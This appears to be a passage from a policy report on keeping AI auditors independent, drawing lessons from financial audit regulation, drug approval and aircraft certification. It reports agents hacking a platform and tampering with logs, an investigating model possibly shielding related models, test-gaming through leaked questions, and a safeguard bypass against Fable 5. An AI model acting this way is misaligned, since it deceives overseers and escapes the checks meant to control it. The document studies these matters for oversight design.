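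Rotation does more, because an auditor in its last year has no renewal to protect and knows that its successor may find whatever it left out. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms when Congress was reforming financial audit in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation is not enough when the client still picks the replacement. With only a few qualified AI auditors to rotate among, each would also expect to get its old clients back before long.

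Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. California's legislators dropped a 12-month cooling-off rule from their auditor registry. A year is a long time to ask an AI specialist with several job offers to wait, but the auditor's employer could pay them during that year, as banks often do when traders leave.

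A levy would be cheap. A rate of 0.2% of revenue would raise $1 million from each developer with $500 million in revenue, which is the lowest estimate that Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of an audit at their second assurance level. They also suggest that audits could be paid for by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, or by large business customers. They recommend no single model, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies.

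A public regulator funded by levies can apparently become as dependent on a client as a private auditor can, if the firms that pay can choose their regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided up to 15% of its revenue. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that this office would supervise it instead of a stricter regulator. Washington Mutual collapsed the next year, and Congress later abolished the office.

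### The proposed clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. The fees would also help new audit firms start up, which matters because the clearinghouse needs several auditors to choose from.

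If Larkfield joined, it would pay the clearinghouse and accept the auditor the clearinghouse assigned. Aldermoor would then have to satisfy the clearinghouse to get more work. The memo argues for private auditors under government oversight partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. That loss of independence is also a reason to worry about the clearinghouse, since politicians with influence over it could have it assign a hostile or friendly auditor to a particular company.

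The proposal's weakest point is that the fees would be voluntary. If Larkfield disliked its auditor, it could leave and stop paying. The clearinghouse would therefore have the same reason to please Larkfield that Aldermoor has now, especially if half a dozen developers supplied most of its income. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory for developers above a certain size.

A voluntary fund could still help with smaller tasks. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run a shared fund for testing general-purpose AI, with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would need a track record in adversarial testing and good security of their own. Non-profit management should also ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling their money.

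### OpenAI's $400,000 in credits

An evaluator can depend on a company without charging it a fee, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when the first data proved too limited.

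The team needed AI to examine what the agents had done, and used an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Stan reported that the model belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. The researchers themselves warned that this could weaken the investigation, according to *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). If the model was biased toward protecting related models, it might have left out the most damaging evidence.

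The credits alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire basic audit. Few non-profits could pay that for one inquiry. OpenAI also decided which week the investigation covered, as one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), notes in a post with the same title. That may have mattered more than the money, because investigators cannot examine what the company leaves out, however many credits they have.

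The team nevertheless published embarrassing findings, including that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. METR also stated that, except where its post noted otherwise, OpenAI had made no further redactions important to METR's conclusions. So there is no sign that the credits made the report more favourable. The risk is that OpenAI could decline to support the next investigation.

A legal right to free access would reduce this dependence. The EU's code of practice already asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to let external evaluators test them for free (Fortune, 2026). A regulator could extend this to the computing power needed for an investigation, and let the investigator choose which model to use. Using another company's model would mean showing OpenAI's confidential records to a rival, so an open-weight model running on the investigator's own machines might be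 safer, if it were good enough.

### Ties other than fees

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep their access to future models. In the model, F includes this access even if no money is paid. Both leading developers now select outsiders to work closely with them. Anthropic chose METR, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

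Amodei compared Anthropic's arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison leaves out that the government employs those supervisors, so a bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and METR has social ties to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

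Other critics object to evaluators' beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Such ties could make an evaluator too harsh as easily as too lenient, and paying the evaluator from a pool would not remove the ties. Disclosure would at least let readers judge, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports of AI evaluations omit the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. It proposes a standard form for reporting them.

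### The case for letting developers pay

Many industries still have companies pay for their own audits, partly because this arrangement scales. A company that needs an audit can buy one without waiting for a public body to fund it and choose a firm, and auditors can expand as demand grows. This is probably the only practical arrangement for the thousands of companies that might want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The argument is much weaker for frontier AI, where a public body might have to assign fewer than ten auditors a year.

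Reputation is the other main defence. An auditor's reports are worth little if customers stop believing them, so a firm with many clients should be unwilling to risk its reputation for one of them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They think reputation works better in markets with few firms, but add that recent American experience shows it is not reliable without regulation. Reputations built over decades did not keep the rating agencies' ratings reliable before 2008, and a new AI auditor with three clients has less reputation to lose.

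Liability could partly offset this by raising S. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, reports that ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, recommended making auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". An auditor that expected to pay damages for a false report would have a reason to resist its client. But courts are slow, as they were for patients with PIP breast implants, and they usually act only after someone has been harmed. The liability shield in the Great American AI Act draft would weaken this restraint by lowering S without changing F.

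## Inspecting the auditors: the record of financial audit regulators

The Gujarat experiment used surprise back-checks to help keep auditors honest. The nearest permanent equivalent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects financial auditors and replaced a system of peer review.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and peer review

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts in partnerships it had set up and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved its accounts year after year. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed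 companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury incorrect instructions on the law, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes a profession-funded system in which accounting firms reviewed one another every three years. Critics complained that it lacked independence and rarely punished anyone. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2001 and found its quality controls sound. Andersen announced the result a month after Enron's bankruptcy. None of the largest firms had ever failed such a review. Reviewers had a reason to be lenient because a rival would soon be reading their own files.

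According to the PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a speech by one of its board members, a congressional report in the 1970s recommended an independent body that would set standards, review audits and publish the faults it found. The report followed the failure of the Penn Central railway company and expressed doubt that accountants could regulate themselves. The profession resisted, and Congress did not create such a body until 2002, when it established the PCAOB.

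### How an inspection works

An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 audits of listed companies. Firms outside the United States had carried out 221 of those audits.

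Suppose Calloway, an invented accounting firm, audits 150 listed companies. Under the procedures the PCAOB has published for 2026, inspectors decide which audits to examine, and Calloway cannot influence the choice. They pick most because they see a heightened risk that the accounts are wrong, and some at random. For one of these audits, of a furniture chain, the inspectors read Calloway's files, interview its staff and find that Calloway accepted the chain's own stock count without visiting a warehouse. They discuss this with Calloway. If its explanation does not satisfy them, they send a written comment form, to which Calloway can reply.

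The PCAOB then decides whether to include the fault in its report. Part I.A lists audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. Part I.B covers other breaches of the rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules. The report calls the furniture chain "Issuer A", so the chain's shareholders would not learn from it that the company's audit was faulty.

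The stock figure might still be right. A Part I.A finding means that the auditor had too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public filings and have no direct access to its managers or books.

Part II of the report covers faults in how the firm runs itself, for example if Calloway promoted partners for winning clients and ignored the quality of their audits. These criticisms stay secret by law if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months to the board's satisfaction. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published the secret part of one firm's report because the firm had missed that deadline.

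This gives firms a strong reason to cooperate, but investors may wait a long time to learn about a firm's weaknesses. According to 2026 discussion slides by PCAOB staff, the board has taken between four months and three years after the deadline to decide whether a firm had done enough. A serious weakness could therefore stay secret for four years after the original report.

Inspectors can also refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement division or the SEC. The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, then a record, over widespread cheating on training tests. The former board member who wrote for the Cato Institute complains that about 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters such as late forms. Those orders brought in only 6% of the fines, so the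 board seems to have saved its heavy penalties for worse conduct. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board divided its enforcement staff into five units in November 2026, one of them named for "super intelligence".

### What the deficiency rates measure

The most widely used measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives this share for each of the six largest firms by year of inspection.

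| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms usually do worse. In March 2025 the PCAOB reported a deficiency rate for all inspected firms of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2024 rate was 61% among small American firms that are outside the global networks and are inspected every three years.

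Inspectors favor riskier audits when they choose files, so none of these figures is the share of all audits that are faulty. Suppose 30 of Calloway's 150 audits are risky and 40% of those are faulty, while 10% of the other 120 are. Then 24 of the 150 audits, or 16%, are faulty. If inspectors choose 20 risky audits and ten ordinary ones, they should find about nine faulty files, a rate of 30%. If they choose ten risky and 20 ordinary audits the next year, they should find about six, and the rate falls to 20% although Calloway's work is no better. The rate can also be too low, since inspectors read only parts of each file and can miss faults.

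This makes the sharp fall in 2025 hard to interpret. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the firms improved so much. Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate down to between 14% and 17%, not 8%, and that there is a chance of about one in 6,000 that EY's improvement was a sampling fluke. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

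Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one, and both steps are secret. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant are both former EY partners, and neither organisation has announced whether they stood aside from decisions about EY. The calculation rules out luck but not a change in which files inspectors chose, and the rates of all six firms had already fallen in 2024. But the PCAOB published a staff study to explain the 2024 improvement and none to explain the much larger one in 2025, which is odd if it believes the new figures.

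Random selection would settle part of this. The PCAOB was already considering more of it in 2015 (Whitehouse, 2015). In the 2026 slides, staff suggest using traditional and random selection to choose 10 to 25 audits for review at a large low-risk firm and 25 to 60 at a riskier one. Inspectors would choose further audits at both based on risk. If the PCAOB published the random results separately, readers could estimate a firm's true rate of faulty audits, though only roughly. Even if inspectors found no faults in 25 random audits, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

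The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality controls and use individual files mainly to confirm that the controls work, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The former board member favours a similar change. A fault in a firm's training or pay can affect hundreds of audits, so it makes sense to look for it directly. But Deloitte's review of Andersen found its quality controls sound, and inspectors could make the same mistake unless they keep reading plenty of files.

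### Whether inspections improve audits

Researchers have tested the effect of inspections in several ways that do not depend on the PCAOB's own deficiency rates. Gipper and colleagues examined whether inspections made investors trust company accounts more. When a company announces higher or lower profits than analysts forecast, its share price should move further if investors believe the figures. The PCAOB introduced inspections in stages between 2003 and 2006, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors it had inspected with those whose auditors it had not yet inspected. Inspections of large audit firms all started at about the same time, so for these firms the researchers used foreign companies listed in the United States as the comparison.

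Share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to the same profit surprise after inspections began. New rules on internal controls took effect at around the same time, but they probably do not explain the effect, because it was at least as strong among companies exempt from them. Two of the researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study. The result also reflects investors' beliefs, which could have been wrong.

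*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that when inspectors identified more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later told more clients that their controls were inadequate. Those clients' controls were in fact inadequate, so the firm was not simply criticising everyone to protect itself. The firm also charged higher fees.

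Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, which made another comparison possible. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned that a client might go out of business. Their clients also appeared to manipulate their profits less. The two groups of auditors had not differed before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries refusing access simply had worse auditors.

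One of those three measures, a warning about the client's survival, is doubtful. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used confidential inspection data and found that audits with this warning were more likely to be deficient, perhaps because some auditors add it to protect themselves. The other two measures still indicate better audits.

Inspection also seems to improve audits that the inspectors have no authority over. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors that the PCAOB oversees. Their audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, so the audit firms evidently changed how they worked in general. The studies make a good case that inspection improves audits, but none establishes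 that the improvement is worth its cost.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

A firm can also do well in inspections by finding out which files the inspectors will read. In 2014 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits it inspected, a much worse record than KPMG's main rivals had. The next year KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official, who brought the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked further lists in 2016 and 2017.

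Senior KPMG partners used the 2016 list to have staff quietly recheck the audits chosen for inspection. KPMG had already issued its opinions, but auditors have 45 days afterwards to complete their files, so staff could fill gaps before the inspectors arrived. In 2017 a KPMG partner reported the leak, and the firm told the authorities. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this misconduct and for cheating on training tests.

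Secret AI tests can be abused in the same way. If Larkfield, the invented AI developer, trained its model on a leaked copy of the questions its auditor, Aldermoor, planned to use, the model would pass, just as the files KPMG rechecked looked better than the rest of the firm's work.

AI tests are harder to keep secret in one respect. KPMG needed an insider to obtain the list, but whenever Aldermoor tests a model on Larkfield's own computers, it sends its questions there, and Larkfield could read them in its logs. Unless Aldermoor can run the model on machines that Larkfield cannot monitor, it should assume that its questions are no longer secret after one use and write new ones for the next audit.

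But leaked questions are easier to detect than leaked inspection lists. Aldermoor could hold back half its questions and use them a month later. If the model refused 99.6% of the first set but only 91% of the second, and the two sets were equally difficult, Aldermoor would have good reason to suspect that Larkfield had trained the model on the first set.

The KPMG leaks also depended on staff moving, or hoping to move, from the inspector to the firm it inspected. A cooling-off period like the one California dropped for auditors would matter even more for officials who know which tests a government plans to run. A cooling-off period would not have stopped Wada from leaking lists while still at the PCAOB, so few people should have access to the full set of test questions, and each access should be logged.

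### The dispute over Chinese audit files

By the end of 2012, 911 foreign audit firms had registered with the PCAOB, but the regulator could not inspect firms in China and some European countries, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*. Many Chinese companies had sold shares in New York, and several had turned out to be frauds. China's government argued that audit files could contain state secrets and barred auditors from handing them over without permission.

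For years, American investors kept buying shares in Chinese companies whose auditors the American authorities had no effective way to inspect. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms for withholding files, and in 2015 four of them settled for $500,000 each. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for investigations but did not let it inspect the firms.

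China allowed PCAOB inspections only after the United States threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted to inventing about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period it later cut to two. The law put around 200 Chinese companies at risk of a ban. In August 2022 the two governments reached an agreement, and PCAOB inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They reviewed eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

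The PCAOB still inspects in China and Hong Kong. An inspector of AI auditors could be refused access, as the PCAOB once was, because a government might well treat the training records or weights of its best models as state secrets. The obvious equivalent of the ban on trading shares would be a threat to exclude those models from the American market, but this would have little effect on a developer with few American customers.

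### Britain's Financial Reporting Council after Carillion

Carillion, a British construction company that also ran services for hospitals, schools and prisons, collapsed in January 2018 with liabilities of nearly £7 billion. KPMG had approved its accounts for 19 years. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which inspects auditors in Britain, had examined one of those audits the year before the collapse. KPMG staff deceived the inspectors by creating false minutes of meetings and altering other documents. A tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million in 2022 for misleading the FRC over Carillion and another client. In 2023 the FRC fined the firm a record £21 million for the audits themselves.

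The forged minutes show a weakness in any inspection that depends on the auditor's own files. An inspector could reduce this weakness by requiring auditors to lock their files soon after an audit and automatically record any later change. This would be easy for AI auditors, whose test results are mostly digital from the start.

MPs called the FRC too passive, and in December 2018 a government review by Sir John Kingman, chairman of the insurer Legal & General, recommended replacing it. The FRC lacked a proper legal basis for much of its work and relied partly on voluntary contributions from those it regulated. The proposed replacement, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, would have had full legal powers and a compulsory levy. It could also have penalised company directors who were not accountants, which the FRC could not do.

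The British government accepted the plan in 2019, consulted on it in 2021 and promised a draft bill in 2024. In January 2026 it shelved the bill to spare companies extra costs. The FRC had meanwhile become tougher, with new leaders and larger fines, which made the change seem less urgent. Congress, by contrast, created the PCAOB less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, while the scandal was fresh. Britain's experience suggests that a government that waits for a series of reviews can lose interest before it legislates.

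### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit able to hire and change its methods as quickly as a private company. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. Until such a body exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are and to publish the results. AI companies would then help pay for the check on their own auditors, so it would be better if most of the money came from insurers and investors, who lose money when an audit misses a problem.

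An inspector could begin by checking whether Aldermoor really sent Larkfield's model 5,000 requests, whether it reported all the results, and whether any of its staff were negotiating for a job at Larkfield. These are simple checks that do not require a settled science of AI safety, and Arthur Andersen's record suggests that auditors with large clients need them. At present, nobody has a duty to carry them out on the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

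To judge harder questions, inspectors would need standards that do not yet exist. Accountants have long-established standards for when a company may count a sale as income, so a PCAOB inspector can tell an auditor that it applied them wrongly. AI auditors have no such standard for how many attempts to make a model misbehave are enough, or for what would show that a model is not hiding its abilities. An inspector who disagreed with Aldermoor on these points would only be offering a second opinion.

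The inspector might then resort to checking paperwork. The former PCAOB board member argues that this has happened in accounting, where inspectors fault auditors who reached the right conclusion but cannot prove that they followed each step. The member's evidence is that deficiency rates rose while fewer companies had to correct their accounts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because better audits could have reduced the number of corrections, and deficiency rates have since fallen. But the risk would be greater in AI, where an inspector would have fewer ways to check whether a conclusion was right.

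Accounting inspectors eventually learn about some of their mistakes, when companies correct their accounts or go bankrupt and people can see what the auditor missed. But this feedback is limited. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The Center, which represents audit firms, uses this figure to argue that deficiencies seldom mean the accounts were wrong, but the figure leaves out errors that nobody has yet discovered. Frontier AI has had security breaches and misbehaving agents to learn from, but no catastrophe that would show which auditors had judged the largest risks correctly.

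An AI inspector could partly make up for this by training a model to have a hidden flaw, giving it to several auditors and seeing which of them find it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth had less access to the model. Regular exercises of this kind would measure auditors' skill directly, though they would reveal less about how well auditors find flaws that nobody has thought to plant. The PCAOB cannot easily run such tests because it has no supply of companies with known frauds.

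The small number of frontier developers would change the inspector's work in other ways. The PCAOB has to sample from thousands of audits, whereas an AI inspector could examine every audit of a large developer each year. It would not need a secret list of audits to inspect, and nobody would have to guess how the uninspected audits compared. But it could not keep a developer anonymous by using a label such as "Issuer A", because readers could easily work out which of half a dozen companies the report described. It also could not calculate a meaningful failure rate for a firm that carried out two audits a year.

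Copying the PCAOB's limits on access would be a mistake. An inspector who saw only Aldermoor's files would not learn about the unguarded copy of Larkfield's weights if Aldermoor had missed it. The inspector would need the right to question Larkfield's engineers and test its systems, at least for a few claims in each audit. Larkfield would understandably object to another group of outsiders handling its secrets, so the law would have to set strict security rules for inspectors as well as auditors.

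The inspector would also have to work much faster than the PCAOB, which published its 2025 reports on the six largest firms in August 2026. Many of the audits those reports covered were of 2024 accounts. If the inspector took that long to criticise Aldermoor's tests, Larkfield would probably have replaced the model by then.

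## Government inspection and delegation to companies

Officials can examine frontier models themselves as well as inspect the auditors who do so. The British and American governments already test some models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. A developer that shares its models voluntarily can stop sharing them after an unwelcome result, which is when outside testing is most useful. The European Union, by contrast, can require developers to give it access.

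### What governments may demand, test and forbid

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Body | May demand | May test | May forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| CAISSI (United States) | Nothing | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing itself, but its parent department has used export controls |
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and access to a model | General-purpose models, if documents leave doubts or the risks look serious | Can call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

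The UK institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the institute, the US government and private testers attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its launch in June 2026. No British law requires developers to take part, so if Larkfield stopped sharing its models, the institute could test only what the public can use.

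The AI Office has had legal powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand a developer's documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to source code, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. However, the AI Act does not require approval before release, so Larkfield could launch a model weeks before the AI Office first asks about it.

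### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US centre signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, the centre, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a thief could do with a stolen model.

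On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a second route. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

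The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The public might therefore wait longer. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify.

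The order says only that its section on model testing does not authorise agencies to require licences, although Defense One reports that the order forbids them to do so. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), a compulsory check before release would probably need an act of Congress, except for companies that sell AI to the government. The administration is unlikely to ask for one. When the administration announced the White House accord in September, Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

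The detailed rules are secret, but in August Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the rules, reported that they cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials from several offices will review the models, which must stay in high-security storage during the review, with a log of everyone who uses them. The rules exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yet a check before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

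A month later, it was still unclear who would examine the models, and the rules had no process for reporting incidents to the public (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

### The order that took two models off the market

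Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary scheme, the government showed that it could stop a release without relying on such a scheme. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

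The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers a 2018 export control law the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never this broadly.

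Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the problem was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let around 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5 before lifting the controls on 30 June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

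Outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown was justified, because most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. But it gave developers a strong reason to cooperate with officials even where no law requires it, because they now know that officials can halt their sales by private letter. In late June, OpenAI limited access to three new models after talking to officials, though it said it did not want government reviews of this kind to become the long-term default.

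Export law was poorly suited to controlling the release of AI models because it sets no safety threshold for a model and no deadline for deciding whether the model meets one. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Drug approval

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, a power that AI testers lack. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It also required proof that a drug works in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States.

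A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its plan for human trials, which the agency has 30 days to stop. The first trials usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. Later trials measure benefits and side effects, first in up to several hundred patients and then often in thousands. FDA staff then examine the data, usually for ten months to a year, and can inspect the factory and the trial sites. The company runs most of the trials, but the agency can demand the underlying data and reanalyse it.

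Access to frontier AI models could also widen as evidence accumulates. Larkfield might give a new model to government testers first, then to 100 security firms and finally to the public, with each expansion depending on the findings from the previous stage.

Companies help pay for the FDA's reviews. In the late 1980s, reviews often took more than two years, so in 1992 Congress introduced fees to hire more reviewers. By the 2026 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take the application to a rival agency. The fee therefore puts much less pressure on the FDA than Larkfield's payments put on the auditor it chose.

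The fees came with deadlines, however, which the FDA renegotiates with the industry every five years. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later, possibly because hurried reviewers missed something. A 30-day window for AI would put testers under similar pressure, especially if a model behaved strangely on day 28.

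Approval also cannot catch every danger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it by then. A regulator still needs reports of harm after release. The White House's framework for AI reportedly does not require companies to make such reports public.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

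The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Suppose the rules require an aircraft door to withstand a certain pressure. Boeing's designers test the door, and an engineer in a special Boeing unit reviews the results. That engineer's signature counts as the FAA's finding that the door complies. Boeing pays the engineer, but the FAA supervises the unit and decides which findings to delegate.

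Delegation saves the government staff and money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Delegation also uses the people who know the aircraft best. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees acted for the FAA, and around 45 officials supervised them.

The dangers became clear with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

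The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had supervised it badly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA reported "undue pressure".

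Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system, then made it more powerful, which the FAA engineers responsible for approving the design did not fully understand. The FAA could have made the same mistake without delegating any work if Boeing had given it the same information. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary found in January 2020 that the delegation system was generally sound.

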